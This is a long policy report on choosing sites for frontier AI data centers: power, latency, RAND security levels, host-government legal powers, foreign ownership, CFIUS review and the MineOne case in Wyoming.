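# Site selection and geographic risk for frontier AI data centers

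## What a choice of site decides

A frontier AI data center is a group of buildings with enough advanced computer chips to train the most capable AI models or run them for users. Developers choose the site early, mostly for its electricity. That choice also determines which government has power over the buildings, which floods and earthquakes can reach them, who owns the land next door, and which power lines and cables feed them. Owners can hire more guards or replace software later, but they cannot move a finished site off a fault line or into another country.

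The chips sit in racks, cabinets a little over two meters tall. Nvidia's widely used NVL72 rack holds 72 AI processors and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a common rack in a non-AI data center, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an explainer from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing. Air cannot remove that much heat, so a liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the processors, and large chillers or cooling towers outside release the heat. Backup generators, usually diesel, stand nearby (the plans for one of Anthropic's data centers list 238). All this outdoor equipment is visible in satellite pictures, so operators cannot realistically protect a site by keeping its location secret.

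Epoch AI also keeps a database of 99 major sites, which range from under 50 megawatts to over 1,000 and have a combined capacity of 20.4 gigawatts. For comparison, New York City's demand peaks at 11 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the typical cost of a gigawatt of server power at $44 billion, including $30 billion for chips and other IT hardware. The remaining $14 billion covers land, buildings, labor, cooling and electrical equipment. The price of land alone would rule out a safer site only if it were extraordinarily high.

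### Training and serving

Training is the long computation that produces a model. Serving, also called inference, is running the finished model to answer users. Uptime Institute's *Choosing an AI training venue* (2026) points out that training involves no exchange with users, so delay on outside networks does not matter and the site can be remote.

When a data center serves a language model, its distance from users has little effect on response time. In Epoch AI's example of a model in Texas, a reply takes 12.5 milliseconds to reach New York, 2,500 kilometers away, and about 50 milliseconds to reach Tokyo, because signals in fiber travel at roughly 200,000 kilometers per second. Those delays are negligible compared with the around 10 seconds the model takes to generate a 1,000-word answer. Distance may matter more for self-driving cars and AI-driven video games.

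The property firm JLL sets a much shorter distance. It says in RCR Wireless' *JLL* that serving requires delays under 10 milliseconds, and that developers therefore build within about 100 miles of large population centers such as Atlanta, Chicago and Phoenix. *AI's Impact on Data Center Deployments and Operations*, from the telecoms research firm TeleGeography, also puts delay-sensitive serving close to users. But the speed of light in fiber doesn't explain the 100-mile figure, since a signal could travel 1,000 kilometers and back in 10 milliseconds. Indirect cable routes and switching equipment add delay, but some of the preference for big cities probably has another reason. JLL itself mentions one, that these are existing, well-connected markets.

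A developer could in principle choose a training site for its security, since almost any place with enough power will do. Serving near users is harder to protect, because it puts working copies of the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) in several places, each with its own neighbors and local risks. A remote site that began with training may also end up serving users, because training hardware has no alternative use except inference, according to Uptime Institute.

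### What there is to lose

Confidentiality means nobody steals the site's secrets, above all the model weights. Integrity means nobody alters them, for instance by adding poisoned data to a training run. Availability means the site keeps working. A flood usually harms only availability, while a capable attacker can target any of the three.

Protecting a training run from loss can make the model easier to steal. During a long run, the developer saves checkpoints, snapshots from which training can resume after a failure. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a study by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, describes a checkpoint as both a recovery mechanism and a portable copy of the model. Storing checkpoints at a second site saves the work if the first site burns down, but gives thieves a second place to steal the model from.

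Four more terms describe how a location leads to a loss. A hazard is an unintentional source of harm, such as a flood. A threat is an actor who chooses when and where to strike. Exposure is what a hazard or threat could reach, and vulnerability is how much damage it would suffer if hit.

An imaginary site has one data hall on low ground by a river and a single substation beside a public road. Flooding is a hazard, and a sabotage team working for a foreign state is a threat. The substation is exposed to both because floodwater can reach it and people can drive up to it. It is also highly vulnerable if its one transformer stands at ground level with no spare. If the owner raises the transformer, builds a wall around it and installs a second one elsewhere on the plot, vulnerability falls sharply. Exposure hardly changes because the site is still beside the river and the road, which only choosing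 a different plot would have avoided.

A site's risk from natural hazards is easier to quantify than its risk from deliberate threats. A century of river records helps predict next year's floods. Records of past attacks are less useful for predicting the next one, because saboteurs who see a new wall can target the cooling equipment or the fiber line instead. Those records are also incomplete. RAND (2024), the US research organization, warned in its study of model-weight security that most advanced state operations never become public, so an estimate based on detected attacks will be too low.

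### From power search to running chips

Developers look for power first. ASHRAE's *Site Planning*, guidance from an engineering society for heating and cooling, makes electricity the primary criterion and warns that the wait for a grid connection can outlast construction. The wait is three to five years or longer in constrained parts of northern Virginia and two to four years in Texas. Because developers prize a short time to power (the time from choosing a site to having enough electricity there), the search for power does much to determine which country and grid region they choose.

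Companies choose a particular plot later, based on other factors. Edwards (2026), in *Study Reveals What Makes Your Community a Magnet for Data Centers*, described research that compared the census tract of each of 212 data centers with four similar tracts that had none. A varied mix of land uses best distinguished the chosen tracts. Substations, major roads and a larger IT workforce also distinguished them, and tracts with extensive fiber networks had nearly triple the odds of having a data center. Climate mattered less than the researchers expected. One of them, Kijin Seong, suggested that it may matter when a company picks a state but become less important than land and infrastructure when the company compares properties. The study covers data centers of all kinds from 11 large technology companies, so it is only indirect evidence about frontier AI sites.

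Permits affect how well a site can withstand power outages. Under the US Clean Air Act, a facility that emits more than 100 tons of pollutants a year faces heavy permitting requirements, and Epoch AI estimates that gigawatt-scale diesel generation could reach that limit within a few hours. In practice, this restricts diesel to short outages. Epoch AI also uses permit files and satellite images to estimate what each large site can do, and a foreign intelligence service can read the same files.

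Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) note in *The Compute Coalition* that borrowers often have to secure funding in advance, and that a delay can force them to renegotiate or make the deal fall through. Acting on a security officer's objection to the location is therefore far more expensive once funding is secured than it would have been before the land purchase.

Construction takes 1 to 3.6 years from groundbreaking to the first gigawatt at the sites Epoch AI tracks. Thousands of workers from many firms pass through, and vetting them is a separate problem. Chips typically arrive at the end, followed by the model weights, which are the asset most worth stealing. The developer therefore chooses the site years before the weights arrive, and quite possibly before anyone knows how capable the model will be.

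The steps overlap and their order varies, but each one closes off some choices.

| Step | What the developer settles | What this fixes for security |
|---|---|---|
| Power search | Country and grid region | Whose laws apply and which armed forces are in range (all three properties); which blackouts the site shares (availability) |
| Land | The plot and its surroundings | Floods, earthquakes and wildfire (availability); who can watch or listen from next door (confidentiality); room for fences and distance from roads |
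| Fiber | Cable routes and entry points | How many cuts would isolate the site (availability); where someone could tap the line (confidentiality) |
| Permits | Layout, generators, water use | How long the site can run without the grid (availability); what the public record reveals |
| Financing | Owners, lenders, deadlines | Who holds rights over the site (all three); how late a change of design can come |
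| Construction | Walls, shielding, cable ducts, installed equipment | Which halls can ever meet a high standard (confidentiality); whether someone hid a device in the structure (confidentiality and integrity) |

An owner can add guards, cameras, access rules and software after a data center is built. The owner can also, at some expense, raise generators above flood level, add a second fiber route, or rebuild a hall with shielding if the business can spare the hall. The owner cannot change the country, the fault line or the grid region at any price, and has little control over the neighbors. Buying the adjoining land is sometimes possible, but fields that are empty today may have a warehouse on them in five years. Laws may also change, and the owner cannot move the site to avoid the new ones.

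### Security levels and what the standards leave out

How much this matters depends on which attackers the developer wants to keep out. The usual scale comes from RAND researchers, who interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry and defined five security levels by the attacker each should stop. A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), keeps the same scale.

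| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access |
| SL4 | Standard operations of leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources |
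| SL5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, with access built up over decades |

RAND defines SL5 more cautiously than the lower levels. A system at any of the first four levels "can likely thwart" its attackers, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Its experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels but disagreed deeply about the two highest. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, and others thought nothing would seriously slow a top state operation.

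RAND's security levels cover only theft of the weights, so a site could meet SL5 and still stand on a flood plain. RAND's one warning about location is that companies will have a significantly harder time in countries whose intelligence services have a history of running cyber or physical operations on their own soil. The benchmarks assume a foreign state working in secret, so they don't cover a host government that can enter the site openly.

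Common security standards do not fill the gap. The Foundation for American Innovation assessed how well the most widely used ones, including the security catalogs of the US standards agency NIST, ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2, would suit a data center with one owner and one tenant that trains frontier models. It found that they were not designed for this setting. They lack adequate rules for checkpoints and for the management network, through which one break-in can spread across a cluster, and they rarely require enough protection against emanations, the stray signals that equipment gives off. Most of these gaps lie inside the building and would be the same in Ohio or Abu Dhabi, but the danger from emanations depends on who can get close enough to pick them up. The study recommends keeping the existing standards and adding AI-specific overlays, which adjust a standard's requirements for one kind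 of system.

A month later, in March 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published version 0.1 of an overlay of this kind, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort that brings together engineers from AI companies, government security specialists and data-center operators. The task force also plans a roadmap and working prototypes, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The document is labeled a preliminary draft and leaves out most of what SL5 would require. It covers only measures that need years of lead time, such as building construction and hardware procurement, because companies cannot retrofit them at short notice. The aim is to keep SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, and to let a company that has prepared put it in place within six months of deciding to.

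The draft aims to protect integrity and availability as well as confidentiality, so it is broader than RAND's scale. It calls for layers of protection that raise the odds of detecting an intruder before the secure area, and says this thinking "should inform site selection and building layout," but it gives no distances or list of places to avoid. Other requirements also affect location. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if secret material is outside locked containers, or within 15 if it is locked away, so a remote site would probably need its own guards on the premises. Each "weight enclave", the isolated network that handles the most sensitive weights, must also be in a single facility, with a physical limit on how fast data can leave. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this may make training across several distant sites infeasible, in which case more of a developer's work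 would depend on one site.

*Data Center Security Principles* (2026), a nonbinding reference guide from the Security Industry Association, recommends in the first of its 12 principles that security staff take part in site selection before anyone buys land or signs a lease. They should weigh threat exposure, present and future neighbors, jurisdiction, and whether the site can meet physical security standards without excessive spending to make up for its location. ASHRAE's engineering guidance recommends 13 practices for choosing a site, on matters from grid capacity to tax incentives. These practices cover natural hazards but not hostile actors.

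By ASHRAE's range, a Texas project that applies for its grid connection at the end of 2026 can expect power between late 2028 and late 2030. Developers have therefore already chosen, or are now choosing, most of the sites that would have to meet SL5 in 2028 or 2029. The exceptions would be sites that generate their own power and are built unusually fast.

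## Jurisdiction and legal exposure

Jurisdiction is a state's legal power to make rules for a place, a company or a person, and to enforce them. A state can often regulate what its companies do abroad, but it cannot send police or inspectors into another country without permission. The host government is therefore usually the only one that can lawfully enter a data center, while other governments have to work through companies and people they can enforce rules against at home.

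### Three grounds for a claim

A state has authority over what happens on its territory, whoever owns the building. It also has authority over companies incorporated there, even when they operate abroad. Other states can also have jurisdiction through a data center's staff and customers. Citizens remain subject to some of their country's laws when they work elsewhere, and some privacy laws protect customers wherever a company processes their data.

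Suppose a US cloud company runs a site in Canada, and a French developer rents it to train a model. One of the engineers is a Chinese citizen, and the finished model serves customers in Germany. Five states then have some legal claim. Only Canada can send officials to inspect the building, but the United States can order the cloud company to produce records, and France can order the developer to do the same. Chinese law obliges the engineer to assist Chinese intelligence, and EU privacy law covers the German customers' personal data.

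*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough indication of how often such claims overlap. It covers 775 existing and planned data-center projects outside the United States. US companies operated only 18% of the projects, but these made up 48% of the total investment value, which the paper uses as a rough proxy for computing capacity. A separate estimate puts 54% of world capacity on US soil. If US companies operate 48% of the remaining 46%, the US government has a possible legal claim over about 76% of the world's computing capacity.

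That figure is rough because Richardson and colleagues could not identify an operator for 36% of the investment value, information about Chinese sites is scarce, and their data ends in late 2024. But the estimate is similar for AI computing alone. Phillips-Robins and colleagues place about three-quarters of advanced AI clusters in the United States and 14% in China. If US companies operate 56% of the clusters elsewhere (their share of AI projects by investment value in the 775-project dataset) and none in China, the total comes to about 81%.

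Richardson and colleagues stress that claiming jurisdiction is not the same as having control. Whether a government can actually obtain data or stop a computation depends on its enforcement power, the company's cooperation and agreements with other states.

### Data residency and legal control

Data residency means the physical location of stored data. Governments often require local storage in the hope of keeping foreign officials from accessing the data, but Bradshaw (2026), in *Compelled Access Does Not Care Where Your Data Lives*, points out that this settles only where the data is stored, not who holds the encryption keys or who can be ordered to produce the data.

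In 2013, US prosecutors obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in a Dublin data center. Microsoft refused to hand them over, and a US appeals court sided with the company in 2016. Congress settled the matter in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires communications and cloud providers under US jurisdiction to produce data they control, wherever they store it. Officials still need a warrant or other legal process. The law would cover a customer's model weights on a US cloud company's servers in Dublin. If a developer kept its own weights at its own foreign site, prosecutors could subpoena the developer directly, because US courts have long required companies to produce records they control abroad.

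According to Richardson and colleagues, China also has laws that compel its companies to hand over data, wherever the data is stored. A government that hires a Chinese operator to avoid US access to its data therefore becomes exposed to Chinese legal demands instead.

European governments have begun to write rules to address this problem. Since September 2025 the EU's Data Act has required cloud providers to publish which jurisdiction their infrastructure falls under. In June 2026 the European Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act with four tiers of sovereignty for cloud services. US companies cannot satisfy its standards while the CLOUD Act applies to them, according to Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026). On November 23 Secretary of State Marco Rubio ordered US diplomats to counter foreign concerns about the CLOUD Act, according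 to The News International's *US CLOUD Act sparks global concerns* (2026).

Companies have tried to reduce their legal exposure through technical measures. Microsoft expanded its "sovereign cloud" in October 2026 with customer-held encryption keys and European oversight of its operators, according to Frontier Research's *Microsoft Is Putting Borders Back in the Cloud* (2026). If only the customer has the key, Microsoft can hand over only encrypted data in response to a legal order.

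Encryption protects stored files well but is less effective during training, because the chips have to compute on unencrypted weights. Confidential computing reduces this exposure by keeping data encrypted until it is inside the processor. But that protection depends on the hardware resisting tampering by whoever controls the building, and a host government could have months to try to break it.

### What a host government can do

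The British and Chinese governments have similar powers on paper over data centers in their countries, although Britain is one of the closest US allies and China is the main US rival.

| Power | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|
| Compelled access | Investigatory Powers Act 2016: ministers can require telecommunications operators to maintain the ability to assist with warrants, including by removing encryption they applied | National Intelligence Law 2017: organizations and citizens must support and cooperate with intelligence work |
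| Search and seizure | Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984: police can search premises and seize evidence under a magistrate's warrant | Counter-Espionage Law, revised 2023: state security officers can inspect an organization's electronic equipment and seize property |
| Emergency requisition | Civil Contingencies Act 2004: emergency regulations can allow the state to take property, with or without compensation | National Defense Mobilization Law 2010: organizations must accept requisition of civilian resources |
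| Export control | Export Control Act 2002: covers goods and transfers of technology | Export Control Law 2020: covers goods, technology and related data |
| Power supply | Energy Act 1976: ministers can restrict the supply and use of electricity in an emergency | Energy Law 2024: authorities can direct supply by order of priority in an emergency |
| Closure | Environmental Permitting Regulations 2016: regulators can suspend or revoke permits, which large sites in England and Wales need for their generators | Cybersecurity Law 2016: penalties include suspending a business and revoking its license |

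The main difference is that a British minister needs approval from a judicial commissioner, a senior judge who reviews surveillance powers, before imposing a standing duty to assist with warrants. China's National Intelligence Law has no comparable check. The British power is still strong, and companies must not disclose the orders they receive. In early 2025 the government reportedly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted cloud backups, and Apple withdrew its strongest encryption option from British customers. The British Act would probably cover a cloud provider that rents out computing, but it is less clear whether it covers a site where a developer trains only its own models.

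Police can seize the equipment of an entire data center. In 2019, several hundred German officers raided CyberBunker, a hosting company that operated from a former military bunker and had criminal marketplaces among its customers, and seized its servers. Officers cannot read an encrypted disk without its key, but a British law from 2000 lets authorities order a person to unlock seized material, with up to five years in prison for refusing in national security cases. Keeping the keys in another country helps if nobody on the local staff can use them.

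A government that requisitioned a data center could erase the machines and run its own models on the chips, even if it could not read the weights already there. There is no widely known case involving a frontier AI data center, and Britain did not use its 2004 powers even during the Covid-19 pandemic. But governments may be growing more willing to intervene in the supply of computing. The proposed EU act would allow Brussels to override chipmakers' contracts in an emergency, according to Tech Times.

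A host country's export controls matter because chips are the most expensive part of a site and, unlike the building, could be moved abroad. If the host country refuses an export license, the owner cannot legally move them out.

The owner's home government can also restrict exports. On June 12, 2026, the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's most advanced models, and the company abruptly suspended access worldwide, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to push back*. A customer in Paris would have lost access whether the model ran in France or in Texas. The administration lifted the ban later that month. European politicians called the episode proof of a US "kill switch," a description the State Department rejected as exaggerated.

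Authorities that control the electricity supply can shut down a site without entering it. In June 2021, authorities in China's Sichuan province told power companies to cut off 26 suspected cryptocurrency-mining sites. These sites were much simpler than AI data centers but depended on the grid in the same way. Encryption doesn't protect against a power cut or a closure order. On-site generation helps only with power cuts, and it needs fuel and usually a permit.

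Governments can also benefit from these powers without using them, because a company that has spent billions on a site has good reason to agree to the host's requests. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say a host can require cloud companies to take local partners, keep data in the country, pay taxes and share knowledge. They compare hosting a meaningful share of the world's AI computing with membership of OPEC, the oil exporters' group, and think that even a host with a single-digit percentage share could do real harm if it could credibly threaten to take that computing offline.

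The owner also has leverage, because the host still depends on foreign chips and a model running locally soon falls behind if its developer stops updating it. This probably makes a friendly host less likely to threaten closure over a minor dispute. That leverage would be less reassuring in a crisis, when a few weeks without the site could matter more than future updates.

### The case for training at home

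Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) sets out the main concerns about foreign sites from a US point of view. Brookings, a Washington think tank, published it in August as a scoping paper with funding from Google.org, the charitable arm of a company that builds data centers around the world. It doesn't conclude that all frontier training should stay in the United States, but its concerns supply the first three premises of an argument for doing so:

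1. A foreign site gives another government legal power over frontier AI.
2. Moving away later is so slow and expensive that the host gains lasting leverage.
3. The United States cannot guarantee the site's physical safety.
4. The United States has enough room and power to do the training itself, and doing so would be safer.

Brookings notes that host countries may be able to compel companies to disclose data or change how they operate, and that even close allies' laws may not match US interests. NetChoice, a technology industry group, adds that a site on American soil has constitutional protection, including due process before seizure. It contrasts this with China, but the contrast is weaker with allies such as Britain and Germany, which also have independent courts. No ally is publicly known to have used its laws to take a frontier model's weights.

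A US site keeps foreign officials out but leaves a US developer fully exposed to its own government. The US government may regard that as an advantage, but a company that had to suspend its best models in June might not.

Brookings compares dependence on a host country to the world's reliance on Taiwan for advanced chips, though it considers such extreme concentration unlikely for data centers. The problem grows with the share of a developer's training capacity located in the host country. A company with ten similar sites could survive losing access to one, but a company whose only gigawatt-scale cluster is abroad would find it very hard to refuse the host's demands.

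The concern about physical safety is strongest in unstable regions. Brookings cites the Iranian drone strikes that damaged Amazon data centers in the Gulf in March 2026, and observes that no agreement with a host country can guarantee that a building will survive. This is a good reason to be wary of the large Gulf sites that President Trump announced in May 2025, but a much weaker reason to be wary of sites in Canada.

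The weakest premise may be that the United States has enough room. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite estimates that AI data centers will consume more than 100 gigawatts worldwide by 2030 and that the United States added only about 50 gigawatts of dependable generating capacity between 2000 and 2023. Local opposition is growing, and some counties already have moratoriums on new data centers. But these problems apply to AI computing as a whole, and the United States could reserve its best sites for training and let other countries host more of the serving.

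### The case for allied sites

Support for building with allies has continued despite these risks. *The Answer to America's Data Center Problem* (Nie Duncan, Constant and colleagues, 2026) proposes solving the US shortage through global partnerships. Phillips-Robins and colleagues make a detailed case for a loose coalition of democracies. Canada has hydroelectric power, northern Europe has renewable energy and a cool climate, and Australia has sun. Many countries' privacy and data rules will require some computing to stay within their borders anyway. Allies that host data centers would also have a larger stake in the success of US technology and less reason to join rival groups or make separate deals with China.

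They are more cautious about the Gulf states, which build quickly but have close ties to China and want AI for surveillance. CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, favors continuing to work with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia under safeguards that would keep them from overtaking the US in computing.

None of this gives a developer much reason to train its most capable model abroad, because training doesn't have to be near customers or satisfy their data rules. The case for using sites in allied countries is much stronger for serving models, but serving requires a copy of the weights at the foreign site, so the model's sensitivity still matters.

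Brookings similarly treats foreign hosting as a question of which assets and workloads can go to which countries, and on what conditions, rather than as a yes-or-no choice. It is particularly concerned about sites that develop frontier models, including those that run models for research. It also says the risks depend on whether a US company operates the site and how closely the host country's aims match those of the United States.

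IFP, an innovation policy think tank, recommends that the US government promote US-operated cloud services over sales of hardware alone in countries that are not close allies. A US operator would give Washington a legal claim that selling the chips alone would not. Transformer, an AI news publication, describes possible requirements for on-site reviews, regular reporting and security commitments from the host government. Reviews can reveal that a host government has broken its commitments, but they cannot stop it from seizing the site.

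Brookings plans to compare countries' access laws in later papers in the series, which is due to run until about May 2027. The scoping paper appears to be the only one published so far, and it does not estimate how likely any of these risks are.

### Two test cases

Suppose a US developer owns and operates a training site in northern England. Britain has every power listed in its column of the table, and the United States keeps its authority over the company. If the developer holds the encryption keys in California, British police who seize the servers may be unable to read the weights. They could still stop the training or order local engineers to help while the machines are running.

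A US-British agreement under the CLOUD Act lets each country's investigators request data directly from the other's providers in serious criminal cases. It was designed for evidence such as messages, and it doesn't settle who would win a dispute over a frontier model.

The US government could also make the site less attractive, even without a dispute with Britain. On November 20, 2026, President Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on US companies that build data centers abroad and said a proposed project in Finland would not go ahead, according to Mollman (2026), in *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*. He gave no details of how the tax would work and said he had not yet discussed it with his officials. A developer in England would therefore need to satisfy both governments, either of which could make the project unworkable.

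If a Japanese company owns a data center in Ohio and rents it to a US developer that runs all the servers, the United States has authority over both the site and the developer. Japan could order the owner to produce what it controls, such as the lease, camera footage and cooling system records, but the owner has no weights to hand over. If the Japanese company also ran the servers, a Japanese order could cover much more. With a Chinese operator, US officials would also have to consider the general duty under Chinese law to assist intelligence work. US investment review can block or restrict some of these deals.

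Foreign ownership also gives the US government more power over the Ohio site. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, a president who declares an emergency over a foreign threat can freeze property in which foreigners have an interest. During armed hostilities, the president can also confiscate the property of foreigners found to have taken part. A nearby US-owned data center with the same chips and tenant would normally face neither risk.

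## Foreign ownership of land, buildings and capital

A foreign investor can own the land under a data center, the building, the company that runs it, or a small share of that company. Ownership means legal title to one of these. Control is the power to make the important decisions about it, such as who manages it and which contracts it signs. An investor can have control with far less than half the shares if the other shareholders are scattered or a contract gives the investor the necessary powers. An investor with only influence cannot make those decisions but can see information, attend board meetings or make its wishes difficult to ignore.

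| What the foreign party holds | What this usually allows at the site |
|---|---|
| Land, leased to the data center's owner | Inspect the plot after giving notice; refuse consent to new buildings, cable routes or a transfer of the lease |
| Building, rented to an operator | Enter for repairs; keep the floor plans; choose contractors for power, cooling and sometimes guards |
| Most of the operating company | Appoint and dismiss managers; choose suppliers; decide who works in the server halls |
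| Minority stake | See accounts and perhaps technical plans; attend board meetings; veto a sale or a large expense if the agreement allows it |
| Loan | Demand regular reports; refuse consent to changes in the project; take over the assets after a default |

Contracts can change the rights that come with ownership. A lease can keep the landlord out of the server halls. A shareholder agreement can give an investor with a 10% stake more say than one with 30%, so the size of a stake is a poor guide to what the investor can do.

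### How CFIUS reviews a deal

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a group of nine senior officials, chaired by the Treasury secretary, that reviews foreign deals for national security risk. President Ford created it in 1975 to study foreign investment. Congress gave the president power to block acquisitions in 1988, and in 2018 it extended reviews to some minority stakes and land purchases. Three kinds of deal now fall within the committee's authority:

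- **Control deals.** CFIUS can review any deal that gives a foreign party control of an existing US business, whatever the business does.
- **Non-controlling investments.** A smaller stake counts if the business deals in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. Lawyers call this a "TID US business," for technology, infrastructure and data. The investor must also gain a board or observer seat, access to nonpublic technical information, or a part in important decisions.
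- **Real estate.** Under a separate set of rules, 31 CFR Part 802, CFIUS can review purchases and leases of land near certain ports and government sites, even if no business changes hands.

The Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026) describes the steps of a review:

1. The parties file a short declaration, which CFIUS assesses within 30 days, or a full notice, which starts a 45-day review. CFIUS can respond to a declaration by asking for a full notice.
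2. The Treasury and a second agency weigh the threat, the vulnerabilities and the consequences, using an analysis from the director of national intelligence.
3. If a risk remains, or a foreign government controls the buyer, CFIUS opens an investigation of up to 45 days. It can add 15 days in extraordinary circumstances.
4. CFIUS clears the deal, sets conditions (known as mitigation), or recommends that the president block it. The president has 15 days to decide.

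A full notice can take 120 days, or much longer if the parties withdraw and refile it to gain time for negotiation. They did so with 51 of the 207 notices in 2025, according to *CFIUS at 50* (2026), an analysis of the committee's annual report by the law firm Kirkland & Ellis.

Filing with CFIUS is mandatory when a foreign government acquires a substantial interest in a TID US business, or when the deal involves a TID US business that makes or develops critical technology subject to export controls. The penalty for not filing can reach $5 million or the value of the deal, whichever is higher. Filing is always voluntary for real estate deals, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Treasury Issues Final Rule Expanding CFIUS's Real Estate Jurisdiction* (2024).

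Parties often file voluntarily because clearance limits later action against the deal, while an unfiled deal stays open to review indefinitely. The Chinese company Suirui bought the US audiovisual firm Jupiter Systems in 2020, and five years later President Trump ordered it to sell the firm. Suirui did not comply, and in February 2026 the Justice Department sued to enforce the order. The department called the suit the first of its kind in a federal district court, according to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review*.

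Presidents rarely block foreign investments, having prohibited 11 deals since 1990, nine of them with Chinese-linked buyers. In 2025 the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) cleared 15 notices with conditions, and parties abandoned another 10 deals. One possible condition is a proxy agreement, under which the investor keeps its economic stake but a person acceptable to CFIUS exercises its governance rights.

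Conditions work only if someone checks them. CFIUS monitored 234 agreements in 2025 but made just 40 site visits, down from 79 the year before, a drop Kirkland & Ellis attributes to lapses in government funding. A data center that had promised to keep its investor's engineers out of the server halls could easily have gone the whole year without a site visit.

### Which data centers are reviewable

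The US government can review a foreign takeover of a company that runs a US data center as a control deal. For smaller stakes, the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *From Server Farms to Security Concerns, Government Oversight Is Redefining Data Center Development* lists three features that can bring a data center within the rules: sharing a site with a submarine cable landing, producing or developing critical technology such as export-controlled computing hardware or AI systems, and holding sensitive personal data about US citizens.

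A frontier training site in the middle of Texas has no submarine cable and may hold little personal data, so its status could depend on the technology test. A company that develops its own models there might meet that test if export controls cover its work, but a landlord that rents out powered halls probably would not, because it only houses technology that others have made. A foreign investor might therefore be able to buy 15% of the landlord, with a board seat and access to the building's plans, without coming under the committee's authority.

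The law firm Kirkland & Ellis expects CFIUS to presume that foreign investment in data centers, and in the power equipment that serves them, is sensitive. The firm also expects CFIUS to closely scrutinize board observers and investors who can see the system architecture. This would make reviews stricter but would not extend the law to more deals.

CFIUS can generally review a foreign purchase or lease of real estate within one mile of the boundary of a listed military installation, or within 100 miles for installations on a second list. JD Supra's *Real Estate Transactions Come Under Increased National Security Scrutiny* counts 162 installations at one mile and 65 at 100 miles. A circle with a 100-mile radius covers more than 31,000 square miles, about the area of South Carolina.

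In December 2024, the U.S. Treasury Department's *Definition of Military Installation and the List of Military Installations* added 40 installations to the one-mile list and 19 to the 100-mile list, and moved eight from the shorter distance to the longer one. One of the eight was Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Dayton, Ohio, whose zone now reaches the large data-center cluster around Columbus. Several commenters had asked for a ban on all foreign land purchases in the United States, and one wanted to stop foreign companies from building within 100 miles of a base. The Treasury replied that a blanket ban would go beyond the law, which calls for judging each deal on its facts. It also declined to apply the new distances to completed deals.

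The real estate rules apply only if the buyer gains at least three of four rights: to enter the land, to keep others out, to develop it and to attach structures to it. The rules mostly exempt land in built-up areas beyond the one-mile zones, and they also exempt some investors from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. Buying through an American company does not avoid review. In an example from the regulations, reproduced by FindLaw, a foreign corporation acquires a US business that then buys land near a base, and the rules cover the land purchase.

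### The MineOne case

In May 2024 President Biden ordered MineOne, a company registered in the British Virgin Islands and majority-owned by Chinese nationals, to give up a data facility in Cheyenne, Wyoming. It was the first time a president had blocked a real estate deal on the advice of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States. MineOne had bought 12 acres in a business park there in June 2022 to mine bitcoin, using specialized computers that run around the clock.

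The bitcoin mine's plot in Wyoming was within a mile of Francis E. Warren Air Force Base, which controls nuclear-armed Minuteman III missiles. A Microsoft data center next door supported the Pentagon, according to The Japan Times (2023). Wolfson (2023) reported in *Feds Cite National Security Concerns Over Wyo. Bitcoin Miners With Ties To China* that the president of a company tied to the mine said investors chose the site because they had secured electricity there. That explanation is plausible, since AI developers also choose sites where they can secure electricity.

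MineOne did not notify CFIUS of the purchase. In August 2022 a Microsoft security team sent the committee a report warning that the location could allow China to conduct "full-spectrum intelligence collection operations." CFIUS learned of the purchase from a public tip, reportedly Microsoft's, and its team that handles unfiled deals began investigating.

MineOne built the facility, and its American partner, Bison Blockchain, was supposed to operate it. According to *CFIUS Authority and History*, a memo for Wyoming legislators (Lower, 2024), Bison alleged in a lawsuit that Chinese nationals and temporary workers had replaced it by the end of 2022. If so, having a US operator gave little protection, because the foreign owner could dismiss it.

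Biden's order, *Regarding the Acquisition of Certain Real Property of Cheyenne Leads by MineOne* (Federal Register, 2024), mainly cited the site's closeness to a strategic missile base and the specialized equipment on the site, some of it foreign-made, which was "potentially capable of facilitating surveillance and espionage activities." CFIUS can accept conditions only if it can verify and monitor them, and it concluded that no agreement with MineOne would meet that standard.

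The order barred MineOne from the site immediately, except for work needed to comply. The company had 90 days to remove its equipment and 120 days to sell the land to a buyer that CFIUS did not object to. It also had to remove the buildings, utility connections and underground work it had added. A change of owner alone would not require this removal, so officials may have worried about devices hidden in the structure.

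Days before the order, MineOne had agreed to sell this site and another in Cheyenne to CleanSpark, a US bitcoin miner, for $18.75 million. CleanSpark eventually paid $22.5 million for the two, according to *Wyoming Bitcoin Company Gets $4.1 Million In Chinese Crypto Mine Settlement* (Cowboy State Daily, 2024). CFIUS approved the buyer, and the site had an American owner by September 2024 (Jean, 2024, *Former Chinese Crypto Mine Near Cheyenne Air Force Base Has New American Owner*).

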